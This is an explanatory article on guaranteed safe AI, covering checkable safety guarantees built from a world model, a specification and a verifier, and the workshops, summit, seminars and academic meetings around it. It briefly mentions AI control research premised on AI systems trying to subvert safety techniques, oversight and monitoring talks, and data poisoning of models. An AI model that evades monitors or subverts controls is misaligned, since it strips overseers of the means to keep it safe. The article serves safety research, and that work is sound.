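# Workshops, newsletters and community organisation around guaranteed safe AI

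## What guaranteed safe AI is and who first supported it

Guaranteed safe AI, usually shortened to GS AI or GSAI, is a family of research proposals for building AI systems with a quantitative, checkable guarantee about what they will do. Developers of today's largest models rely mainly on testing. They run the model on many inputs and have people try to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Tests can find failures, but they can't rule out the ones nobody thought to look for. Under GS AI proposals, the developer would provide an explicit description of the system's surroundings, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a certificate that the system keeps to that statement. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) gave the family its name.

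From 2024, supporters of guaranteed safe AI set up workshops, a monthly online seminar, a mailing list, a paper club and a newsletter. In 2026 they added a hackathon and a fellowship. The supporters came from research fields with different publications and conferences, so much of this organising aimed to get them talking to one another.

### A tank, a controller and a checker

Suppose a gas tank can safely hold a pressure of 10 bar, and an AI controller decides once a minute whether to open the inlet valve. The controller may be a neural network whose workings nobody understands. It has no direct line to the valve, though. Each command goes first to a checker, and if the command fails the check, the valve stays shut for that minute. (The numbers here are only for illustration.)

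The world model describes how commands affect the tank. It needs only two rules: the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar in a minute with the valve open, and it does not rise in a minute with the valve shut. The real rise might be 0.3 bar on most days, but the model deliberately allows for more, as Dalrymple and colleagues ask for wherever feasible.

The safety specification is that the pressure in the tank never exceeds 10 bar. This rule is about the tank rather than the controller's commands, so the checker needs a world model to link those commands to what happens in the tank. Without one, a checker could only confirm that certain inputs lead to certain outputs.

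The verifier is the checker. At 9.3 bar, opening the valve would raise the pressure to 9.8 at worst, so the checker allows the command. At 9.7 bar, the pressure could reach 10.2, so the checker keeps the valve shut. A general proof follows by induction. If the pressure starts at or below 10 bar, it is still at or below 10 bar a minute later, because the checker only allows an opening that ends within the limit, and a shut valve adds no pressure. The same holds for every later minute, whatever the controller commands, so the proof does not depend on how the controller works. Dalrymple and colleagues say more generally that their approach makes no assumptions about how the developer produced the AI.

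Now suppose that the sun heats the tank while the valve is shut. The pressure rises past 10 bar even though the proof is correct, because the second line of the world model was false. The tank could also become unsafe if the gauge reads low, if the tank has rusted and 10 bar was the right limit only when it was new, if the checker's code has a bug, or if a technician wires the controller straight to the valve. The guarantee holds relative to the model and the specification, and only if every command passes through the checker.

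Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a very simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given minute, the formula guarantees only about a 59% chance of staying within the limit all year. If the chance of failure is one in a billion, the same proof guarantees about 99.95%.

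For this reason the position paper also recommends monitoring the world model while the system runs. If the pressure climbs with the valve shut, the model is wrong, and a backup, such as a mechanical relief valve, should take over. Switching the system off may not be an option, because nobody should disable a self-driving car's controller mid-journey. Operators can also deploy a system for a fixed period and require fresh verification at the end, so that each proof has to cover less time.

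An appendix to the paper states the definition in symbols. A policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that value. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V's output for (π, m) lies in some permissible set. The model returns a *set* of distributions to allow for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can justifiably put a probability on. The tank's model, for example, gives an upper bound of 0.5 bar on the rise but doesn't specify which values within that bound are more likely.

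Guarantees vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, where level 1 is ad hoc testing, level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read and check. They count level 8 and above as strong guarantees. The tank example is easy enough to reach level 10. Its specification is at level 3 of 7, a hand-written rule for one limited property, while level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context. The paper's own examples include translating computer code, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stabilising the climate.

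### Formal methods, Lean and secure program synthesis

The checker in the tank example comes from an older discipline called formal methods. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal methods as the rigorous mathematical specification, design and verification of systems, with proof at the core. In the usual procedure it describes, an engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. The verifier reports whether the system satisfies the property and, if it doesn't, typically provides a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. Chip designers use such tools routinely, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the users.

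Software has notable examples too, such as seL4, an operating-system kernel that its makers checked mathematically against a formal specification. But *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that the correctness of ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas the designer of an AI system knows its environment only in part. A robot's world model, for example, has to describe homes and people.

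Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a program writes a proof, and the computer checks every step. For the tank, one would define the checker's rule, state as a theorem that the pressure after any number of minutes is at most 10 bar, and write out the induction. Lean then accepts the proof or reports where it fails. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) counted over 100,000 human-proven theorems that Lean had checked by 2023. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. An untrusted AI system can therefore write the proof, since a false proof will not pass.

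Secure program synthesis means generating code, usually with AI, together with a specification and evidence, ideally a proof, that the code meets it. One precursor is proof-carrying code, software that includes a proof of its own compliance, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they rated the last two tasks as the really hard ones. They want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping.

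The position paper gives two examples close to this. In one, an AI system translates a program from C to Rust and proves that the two versions do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain classes of security flaw. In the other, it replaces old, buggy software with verified code. For the translation task, the world model needs only assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do, not a description of a household or an economy.

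### Seven agendas under one name

Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design back as far as the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. They point out that several existing research agendas have converged, sort these by the strength of the guarantee each would give, and argue that the whole family deserves more money and attention. They name seven agendas as central examples.

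Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed systems that learn to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a form a machine can verify. The position paper builds on this idea for its verifier, in which one model translates statements, another proves them, and those that pass the formal checker become training data.

Wing wanted to verify machine-learned models directly. Traditional verification shows that a system M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. She proposed D, M ⊨ P, where D states the assumptions about the data, including data the model has not yet seen. Choosing D is awkward because a fairness or robustness property does not need to hold for every conceivable distribution of data, so someone has to specify the class of distributions that matter.

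Seshia and colleagues specified the behaviour of the whole system rather than of each component. It may be impossible to define formally what it means for a car's vision software to recognise a pedestrian, but it is straightforward to write a requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object, without referring to vision.

Stuart Russell's agenda of "provably beneficial" AI starts from human preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related game from work Russell co-authored, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. The machine does well only by paying attention to the human, and a natural property to verify within the game is that the machine benefits the human.

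Tegmark and Omohundro extended the idea furthest into hardware. They want chips, drones and DNA synthesisers that physically cannot run a program or carry out an action unless it comes with a proof of compliance.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the thesis for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

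The remaining agenda replaces the single world model with many. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes an AI that tracks every hypothesis compatible with the data and gives simpler ones more weight. It then rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts serious harm. In the tank example, one hypothesis would be that sunlight heats the gas, and the checker would have to allow for it until the readings ruled it out. The main danger is that the AI misses a plausible hypothesis altogether. Bengio has since become scientific director of the organisation LawZero, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he described his approach as training AI to be honest.

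These proposals differ in how much they rely on neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people finally deploy will not be neural networks, because the insides of neural networks are too messy to verify, while Bengio relies on very large neural networks to estimate his probabilities. The position paper treats the proposals as a portfolio, in which narrow or partial successes would be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail.

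The places where the seven agendas appeared have little in common either:

| Agenda | Year | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy | 2020 | A conference on computer mathematics |
| Wing | 2021 | *Communications of the ACM*, a general computing magazine |
| Seshia and colleagues | 2022 | The same magazine, after a 2016 white paper for a Carnegie Mellon workshop |
| Russell | 2022 | A conference on intelligent user interfaces |
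| Tegmark and Omohundro | 2023 | A preprint |
| Dalrymple | 2024 | A funding agency's programme thesis |
| Bengio | 2024 | His own blog |

### Seventeen authors from different fields

The position paper has 17 authors. David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting. The paper lists six more as core authors: Yoshua Bengio (Mila and the University of Montreal), Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia (Berkeley), Max Tegmark (MIT), Steve Omohundro (Beneficial AI Research) and Christian Szegedy (then at x.AI). The other nine are Alessandro Abate, Joseph Halpern, Clark Barrett, Ding Zhao, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Jeannette Wing, Joshua Tenenbaum, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber. Ammann, of the research initiative Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, and Goldhaber, of the safety lab FAR AI, coordinated the project.

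The people on this list come from fields including machine learning, program verification, control and AI safety. *AI for automating mathematics* describes Szegedy as a mathematician and machine-learning researcher who discovered adversarial examples, the small changes to an input that fool a neural network. Tegmark works in a physics department. Abate has published on synthesising provably safe digital controllers. Halpern co-wrote work on causation that the paper's tentative definition of harm follows. Seshia has presented at Computer Aided Verification, and Skalse at the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS. Some had already worked together across these fields, as Skalse, Abate and Russell did when they wrote together for ICML.

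The fields also state their goals differently. Seshia and colleagues observe that formal methods researchers typically write a requirement as a logical formula, which a system either meets or doesn't, while machine-learning researchers write a cost or reward function to optimise. The position paper has a footnote on the word "safety" because it has a narrower technical meaning in formal methods than in AI.

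*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already listed collaboration between machine-learning and verification researchers as an open problem. Wing reports that Columbia University held a symposium that brought together researchers in formal methods, security, fairness and machine learning. But no established conference obviously suited all 17 of the guaranteed safe AI paper's authors. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple say a key cause of the paper was the government-run AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where they realised how similar their agendas were. Supporters then held their own workshop in Berkeley in April 2024, a month before the paper came out.

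## Workshops, a summit and sessions at academic meetings

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI organised three meetings between April 2024 and March 2025, and the subject was on the programme of a fourth, larger one. Some supporters also spoke at academic meetings on AI safety and verification. Those meetings had other purposes and mostly other organisers, and one had origins going back eight years.

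### Berkeley and Vienna, 2024

FAR.AI hosted the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* in Berkeley on 19 April 2024. Its event page describes the guests as leading AI scientists who had arrived at similar approaches independently, so the organisers presumably chose whom to invite. FAR.AI says the workshop resulted in the position paper. Seventeen people rarely write a paper from scratch in the few weeks between the workshop and publication, so a draft probably existed before the workshop.

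Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about guaranteed safe AI, later mentioned a "Safe By Design" meeting at FAR Labs, FAR.AI's space in Berkeley. In *November December 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in January 2025, he says only that it took place the previous year, so it may be the April workshop under another name. A speaker from Topos, a research institute, talked there about version control, the software that merges edits from several people. Git, the most common such program, compares files line by line. If one person adds a row to a table and another adds a column, Git reports a conflict over the whole new row, although the two edits clash in only one cell. Such conflicts would be an obstacle for a world model that many people and AI systems edit at once.

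Guaranteed safe AI reached a bigger audience on 21 July 2024, at the Vienna Alignment Workshop. FAR.AI held the workshop just before the machine-learning conference ICML, as part of a series that had started in San Francisco in February 2023. Its committee came from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Safety Institute, Oxford, the University of Texas at Austin and FAR.AI, and included none of the position paper's authors. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports 129 participants, 11 invited speakers and 12 lightning talks. Nearly 100 people stayed for an informal follow-up the next day.

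The programme's "Guaranteed Safe AI and Robustness" section had two talks. Stuart Russell argued that adding safety measures to existing AI systems is like trying to tame an alien technology. He wanted developers to design for safety from the outset, with formal guarantees and the rigour of aviation and nuclear engineering. Nicholas Carlini drew lessons from a decade of research on adversarial attacks. He said that researchers had published thousands of papers on the problem but made little progress, and he asked the alignment field to choose its problems carefully and develop better ways of evaluating solutions. His advice would apply to any safety research, and of the seven full-length talks that Tan describes, only Russell's was about guarantees.

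The next workshop in the series met in Santa Cruz on 24 and 25 October 2024 and drew 160 people. FAR.AI's *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* lists evaluation, robustness, interpretability and governance as themes, but no longer guaranteed safe AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds probably gave a talk there criticising formal verification. FAR.AI dates the recording to the day before the workshop opened, but it also dates most of its Vienna recordings a day early. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), he said that he likes formal verification and sees value in a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers substantially over-claim. He then disputed three of the reasons people give for promoting it. The complaint about over-claiming also applies to guaranteed safe AI when a supporter speaks of a guarantee without saying that it holds only relative to a world model and a specification.

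### A small meeting about proofs

Dougherty handled the invitations for a much smaller event, the Proof Scaling Meeting, held in Berkeley on 5 and 6 December 2024. Proof scaling means using machine learning to produce far more formal proofs than people can write by hand. The organisers planned for 20 to 40 people at Lighthaven, a conference campus, and summed up the subject as "AIxFV", short for AI and formal verification. In the meeting's *Docs*, they call proof scaling an important component of several AI safety agendas and say they want practitioners and academics to concentrate on the practical side.

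People got places at the meeting by asking for them. On 8 October, in *Proof Scaling Meeting in Berkeley*, a thread in the Lean community's public chat, Quinn (2024) invited any reader to fill in a form but promised nobody a place. Three weeks later he confirmed the dates and asked those interested to message him. On 15 November he told *guaranteed-safe-ai*, the supporters' mailing list, that there was room for more. A meeting for at most 40 people therefore still had free places three weeks beforehand, even though he had advertised it to both groups.

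The programme for the first day of the Proof Scaling Meeting lists nine talks, after an opening session that gave a minute each to anyone who was hiring. Max Tegmark gave the keynote, on how proof scaling can make AI safer. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that has led formal methods projects for businesses and governments, asked where people use proofs today. He wrote in his abstract that developers build the vast majority of deployed systems without proofs, with a few recent exceptions in hardware, in crypto and at the big cloud providers. Evan Miyazono of the nonprofit Atlas Computing spoke about compliance and AGI. Jason Gross presented work that uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal parts do, to obtain guarantees about the network. Dawn Song of Berkeley closed the day with a roadmap for formal mathematical reasoning and for building provably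 safe and secure systems.

The other four talks were about tools and benchmarks for AI systems that do mathematics or write proofs. Two presented Pantograph and LeanDojo, which connect machine-learning models to Lean, and a third covered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In the fourth, Ronak Mehta and Dougherty presented FVAPPS, a benchmark of 4,712 programming tasks. It builds on APPS, an older collection of puzzles in which a model writes a Python program and a computer runs it on some test inputs. Mehta and Dougherty turned the tests into general theorems in Lean and left the proofs blank. For example, a test that a program sorts one particular list correctly would become a theorem that it sorts every list correctly. The model has to write the program and prove the theorem. They tried this on 100 randomly selected tasks with 406 theorems, and the models of late 2024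 did poorly. Anthropic's Sonnet proved 30% of the theorems and Google's Gemini 18%.

This programme was almost entirely about the verifier, one of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI. No talk had a title about world models, and FVAPPS provides the specification with the task. Someone who worked on Lean tools could have found the day useful without any interest in guaranteed safe AI. This probably made it easier to attract people who weren't already supporters, but it also makes it hard to tell how many guests became supporters.

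The second day had no fixed programme apart from meals. Dougherty's newsletter for November and December discusses FrontierMath at length but does not report on the meeting. FVAPPS became public in February 2025, although most of the work on it was clearly complete before December.

### The San Francisco summit and what followed

The largest gathering of leading supporters was the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, held in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025. Miyazono, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber organised it, and FutureHouse, a research lab, provided the venue. The organisers describe the guests as leading researchers, funders and industry experts. Nine people gave presentations. Seven of them had co-written the position paper (Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Steve Omohundro, Clark Barrett, David Dalrymple and Sanjit Seshia), and the other two were Song and Luke Ong. The rest of the two days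 went to breakout discussions and free time for starting collaborations.

The organisers wanted the summit to identify what was holding the field back, but they don't list on its site which bottlenecks the guests identified or who agreed to work on them. The April 2024 workshop had brought together fewer strands of work but produced a publicly available paper. If the summit had similar effects, they came through private conversations and later projects, which outsiders can't easily trace.

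Afterwards, the organisers wrote that the guests' interest had led them to look into another event in autumn 2025. It probably never took place. The summit's site still carried the same sentence in May 2026, and nobody seems to have announced a date or venue. A smaller meeting could have happened privately.

FAR.AI didn't repeat its workshop either. Its list of *Past Events*, which runs to July 2026, includes only one Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop. The lack of a repeat means little by itself, because the workshop's main product was a paper, and the paper was finished. But the list does include two meetings of ControlConf, a conference on AI control, in London in March 2025 and in Berkeley in April 2026. Researchers in AI control look for techniques that reduce security risks from an AI system even if the system is trying to subvert them. They start from the same place as the gas tank example,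 where the checker has to work whatever the controller commands, but they don't generally demand a proof.

The closest thing to a successor on FAR.AI's list is the Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development, which it ran with the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco on 17 May 2026, alongside a major computer security conference. They invited funders and people from machine learning, hardware security, cryptography and computer security to discuss infrastructure for "secure and verifiable AI". The workshop's subject is closer to AI security than to the three-part design, and FAR.AI's description does not mention world models or formal specifications, despite the word "verification" in the title.

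### Meetings that verification researchers already had

Verification researchers were meeting to discuss AI before guaranteed safe AI had a name. In October 2023, seven months before the position paper, Ichiro Hasuo, Einar Broch Johnsen and Martin Leucker ran a four-day meeting at the Shonan Village Center in Japan. Their report was titled *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems* (Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker), which also describes the subject of several talks at the San Francisco summit.

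The Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) met in Zagreb on 21 and 22 July 2025, alongside the 37th Computer Aided Verification (CAV) conference. It was the second symposium according to the proceedings cover, but Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in their *Preface* to the same volume, count it as the eighth because they include the years of two earlier workshops, FoMLAS and WOLVERINE, which merged to form it. A call for papers circulated on DMANET (2025), a mailing list for theoretical computer scientists, also describes the merger.

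Anyone could submit work to SAIV. The organisers received 28 submissions, sent each to three reviewers and accepted 13: eight regular papers, a case study and four extended abstracts. The programme also included more than 20 posters and six invited talks. The organisers divided the subject into formal methods for AI and AI for formal methods. The December meeting in Berkeley had used almost the same division, labelled "FV4ML" and "ML4FV".

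SAIV also hosted the sixth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, in which researchers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. One standard property the tools check is local robustness, which means that a network's output stays the same when its input changes by less than some small amount. In the ACAS Xu benchmark, a family of networks for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft, the tools check that certain inputs lead to certain outputs.

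Properties like these concern only the network. Such a tool might prove that the tank's controller always signals the valve to shut when the gauge reads above 9.5 bar, but without a world model the proof would give no information about the pressure. Much of this work could therefore contribute to guaranteed safe AI even if the researchers doing it have no view on the larger proposal.

Attendance at SAIV is weak evidence of a new community, because the symposium would almost certainly still have met in Zagreb, with the same competition and most of the same 28 submissions, if nobody had written the position paper. Many of the people there were probably in town for CAV anyway. High attendance would be a sign that AI verification is a healthy research field, which was already true, but it would reveal very little about whether guaranteed safe AI had won anyone over.

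The two groups also had some contact, which is better evidence. Ammann, who works on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, gave one of the six invited talks in Zagreb. The other five speakers came from universities in Birmingham, Delft, London, Antwerp and Kyoto. In February 2025 a member of the supporters' mailing list, writing from the research initiative that Ammann co-founded, had posted the symposium's announcement to the list, and another member replied enthusiastically. In both cases supporters were approaching or taking part in a symposium that verification researchers had set up. If supporters had also influenced verification researchers, one would expect papers at SAIV to adopt the combination of world model, specification and verifier, and verification researchers to organise events under the guaranteed safe AI name.

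The summit did not return in 2026, but SAIV met in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July as part of FLoC, a gathering of several logic conferences. According to the publisher's description of the proceedings, *AI Verification*, the organisers accepted 17 full papers and four competition contributions from 34 submissions. That is a modest increase on 2025, and meeting at FLoC may explain much of it. The *2nd CfP* (DMANET, 2026) announced a new track reserved for work also submitted to one of four other FLoC conferences, so the organisers drew some of their extra papers from the established logic and verification field.

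Other researchers have started newer series. Lee, Shah and colleagues held their second workshop on "AI verification in the wild" on 26 April 2026, at the machine-learning conference ICLR (*VerifAI-2*, 2026). One of the organisers, Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT, also took part in a 2025 workshop in Philadelphia, where the distance between the two groups was especially clear.

### The NSF workshop in Philadelphia

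That invitation-only workshop took place at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025, ten days before the San Francisco summit. According to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* page, the workshop was also a meeting for grant holders in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds and set up with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Most of the grant holders came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery. The organiser, Rajeev Alur, also invited researchers in machine-learning theory and natural language processing to widen the discussion.

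The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), lists about 80 participants. They include none of the position paper's 17 authors and nobody who organised the summit or gave a presentation there, although the two events took place in the same country within a fortnight and both were about how to get rigorous assurances about AI systems. The report does cite the position paper once, as one of three recent surveys of safety analysis. Another is the verification paper by Seshia and colleagues.

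They mainly recommend that researchers make safety a main objective when designing learning algorithms, alongside accuracy. They argue that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to profit from, so it is a good subject for academics with government funding. They also want closer work between researchers who study what assurances people need from AI, those who design learning algorithms, those who train large general-purpose models, and those who check systems with formal methods.

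The participants split into four working groups by topic. The group on definitions found that researchers use "safety" in at least three ways. Some mean that a system stays out of certain states, as with the tank and its limit of 10 bar. Others mean that it withstands an attacker. Still others consider the people who deal with the system, who may find it unsafe even when it meets a formal definition. On that last view, a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe. Context also matters, since a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. The group asked for specification languages that can combine absolute rules with statistical ones and capture abstract properties such as whether people perceive a system as safe. The upper levels of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications also require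 such a language.

The discussion of design shows that much of the guaranteed safe AI vocabulary has older equivalents. Control engineers have long worked with "safe sets" of states and with "forward invariance", which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it. The induction in the tank example is a proof of forward invariance. The group was concerned that learned components, such as a vision system that guides an aircraft's autopilot, are hard to verify in this way, and that a controller may face events its designers did not plan for. In healthcare, regulators rely on clinical trials, which suit structured data and a fixed product, but developers may want to retrain a model whenever new patient data arrives.

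The group on safety analysis compared several kinds of assurance. Formal verification can cover the worst case, but the tools work poorly on large systems and require assumptions about the environment. Statistical guarantees suit complex systems better, but they can miss rare events and may fail when the data changes. A third option is to monitor the system while it runs and block unsafe actions, which is roughly what the tank's checker does. The participants suggested combining these methods and stating every assumption.

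Some participants in Philadelphia also raised an objection relevant to the position paper's preference for pessimistic world models. They worried that overestimating the worst case could produce systems so cautious that they are less safe. The tank's checker allows for a faster rise in pressure than usually happens, so it sometimes keeps the valve shut unnecessarily. If the tank supplied oxygen to a hospital, this could cause harm. The specification would then need a second rule setting a minimum supply, and the verifier might find no way to satisfy both rules under the pessimistic model.

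The last group dealt with attacks on large language models and AI agents. Its members liked the idea of formally bounding a neural network's behaviour but considered it hard to achieve in practice for large language models. They recommended more work on data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with training data, and on agents that use tools, control robots or work in groups. They also saw promise in interpretability.

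### Counting the talks at the Simons Institute

The third academic meeting, "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs" (large language models), ran from 14 to 18 April 2025 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. Bengio, one of the position paper's core authors, organised it with Siva Reddy, Sasha Rush and Umesh Vazirani. It was a joint event between the institute and IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, and part of a longer series of events on language models. Anyone could register to watch online, and IVADO paid for 32 professors and students to travel from Canada.

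In IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* announcement, the organisers asked how to keep a superintelligent language model safe and aligned with humans. They proposed topics including Bayesian and reinforcement-learning views of safety and "theoretical frameworks" for alignment, but didn't mention verifiers or formal specifications. The agenda lists 23 talks and a panel discussion. The table classifies the talks by their titles or, where a title was unclear, by IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), a summary of the week that draws on participants' impressions.

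| Subject | Talks | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantees | 4 | Irving, Goldwasser, Dalrymple, Hilton |
| Robustness | 3 | Reddy, Gidel, Raghunathan |
| Interpretability | 3 | Grosse, Sridhar, Steinhardt |
| Governance | 0 | |
| Oversight and monitoring | 3 | Barak, Perez, Piliouras |
| Human values, and negotiation between AI systems | 2 | Lowe, Courville |
| Measuring capabilities and risks | 2 | Cohen, Hendrycks |
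| Other or general | 4 | Malkin, Song, Pal, Murfet |
| No title given | 2 | Bengio, Kolter |

Four of the 23 talks were about formal guarantees, and six were about robustness or interpretability. None was mainly about governance, although IVADO reports that the subject came up during the week, partly through Bengio's arguments for treating AI as a public good.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Jacob Hilton's talk, "Probabilistic Safety Guarantees Using Model Internals", could also count as interpretability. Bengio's lecture has no title on the agenda, but his own proposal is about safety bounds, so it may well belong in the first row. Nikolay Malkin spoke about a way of training neural networks to approximate Bayesian probabilities, which Bengio's proposal would need. Moving Bengio's and Malkin's talks to the first row would bring it to six out of 23, still only about a quarter.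 IVADO's summary suggests a similar share, since formal guarantees are one of the six themes it uses to group the week's technical and policy discussion.

Even the four talks in the first row treated guarantees differently. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute asked whether "asymptotic" guarantees, which hold in a mathematical limit, are possible when people supervise AI systems with the help of other AI. Hilton wanted to derive probabilities from a model's inner workings. Shafi Goldwasser looked at what cryptographic theory might offer AI safety. Only Dalrymple's talk, "Safeguarded AI Workflows", clearly belonged to the programme based on a world model, a specification and a verifier.

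Most of the speakers were working on ways to make language models safer without any formal guarantee, so "guaranteed" in the title described what the organisers hoped researchers would eventually achieve. A count of events with "guaranteed" and "safe" in their titles would include this week, which would overstate the activity around guaranteed safe AI several times over. It would also miss SAIV, where a larger share of the work concerned formal proof, because its title refers only to verification.

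IVADO planned a follow-up series for the autumn of 2025. Its title was "Autonomous LLM Agents: Risks and Scientific Challenges".

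## The monthly online seminar

The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars began in April 2024 as a monthly online series that anyone can register for and join. Most other meetings organised by supporters of guaranteed safe AI took place only once. The seminars' organiser, Orpheus Lummis, founded a small Canadian non-profit first called Horizon Events and later Horizon Omega.

Each session lasts an hour, half for a talk and half for discussion (Lummis, 2025, *Speaker recommendations for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars*). It usually takes place on the second Thursday of the month at 1 p.m. Eastern time, and Lummis posts the recording on YouTube. Applying to speak takes much less work than submitting a paper to SAIV. Lummis invited anyone with related work to fill in a five-minute form (2025, *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2025*).

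### From "provable" to "guaranteed"

The series was originally called the Provable AI Safety Seminars. According to posts by Horizon Events, the first session took place on 11 April 2024, eight days before the Berkeley workshop. Justice Sefas spoke about gatekeepers for systems that learn by trial and error, and Roman Soletskyi spoke about verifying neural networks. In a May talk, *Provable AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro argued that the laws of physics and mathematical proof are the only guaranteed ways to constrain powerful AI (Omohundro, 2024).

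By 19 June the invitations used the new name, "Guaranteed Safe AI". Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024) explains that the term had only recently become established and better reflected the plan to discuss a broad field. The position paper had come out in May, and its guarantees include bounds on the probability of failure.

Some of the talks that summer would not have fitted well in a series about proofs. In June, Kaufmann's *Gaia* proposed a decentralised system that computes safety assessments from many people's models of the world and statements of what they value. In August, Ségerie and Gédéon's *Constructability* suggested using language models to build other AI systems in a form that people can read and review. Such a system would be easier to verify than a neural network, but reading a program doesn't prove that it is safe.

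### What the speakers wanted to guarantee

Yoshua Bengio spoke on 14 November 2024 about a "Bayesian oracle", an AI that only estimates the probability of an answer, given a question and some data. In *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, he asked what could go wrong even if those probabilities were perfect. One danger is that the true theory of the world is in the minority among the theories that fit the data.

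Suppose the readings from the gas tank leave two theories open. The first has a probability of 90% and puts the risk of opening the valve at 0.1%. The second has a probability of 10% and puts the risk at 50%, because it allows for the sun heating the tank. (These numbers are again illustrative.) The average risk is about 5%, but if the second theory is true, the real risk is ten times that.

The talk was based on a paper by Bengio, Cohen and Malkin. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* derives bounds on the probability of harm under the true but unknown theory. Like Bengio's earlier proposal, it relies on cautious but plausible theories, so in the example the checker would use the 50% estimate and keep the valve shut. The paper has one result for independent data points from a single fixed source and another for data without those properties.

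All this assumes that somebody has built the oracle. In practice a neural network would have to approximate it, and Bengio asked whether training might leave loopholes where the network underestimates harm. A forum post about the paper, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*, describes getting the oracle as the hard part, and its author expects many readers and Bengio to agree. Getting honest estimates of harm might require solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the unsolved problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The bounds therefore contribute to the theory, but engineers can't yet use them to protect anything.

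Louis Jaburi's talk on 12 December covered proofs about the network itself. He presented two papers and took his title from one of them, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024). Gross and his colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of K numbers, then proved lower bounds on how often it gets the answer right. Jason Gross had spoken about similar work at the Proof Scaling Meeting a week before Jaburi's talk.

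The obvious proof runs the network on every possible input. If the input is K = 4 numbers, each from 1 to 64, that takes almost 17 million runs, and each further number multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof needs some understanding of how the network finds the largest number, so that one argument can cover many inputs. Gross and colleagues created 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and checked that the proofs carried over to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

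Gross and his co-authors also identified a serious obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of how a network works is approximate, and the part it leaves out may have no pattern that a short proof could use. The proof must then allow for the worst case of each leftover error, and these allowances compound until the bound is too loose to be useful. A network that picks the largest of a few numbers is tiny compared with a commercial language model, so the method is still far from practical for models of that size.

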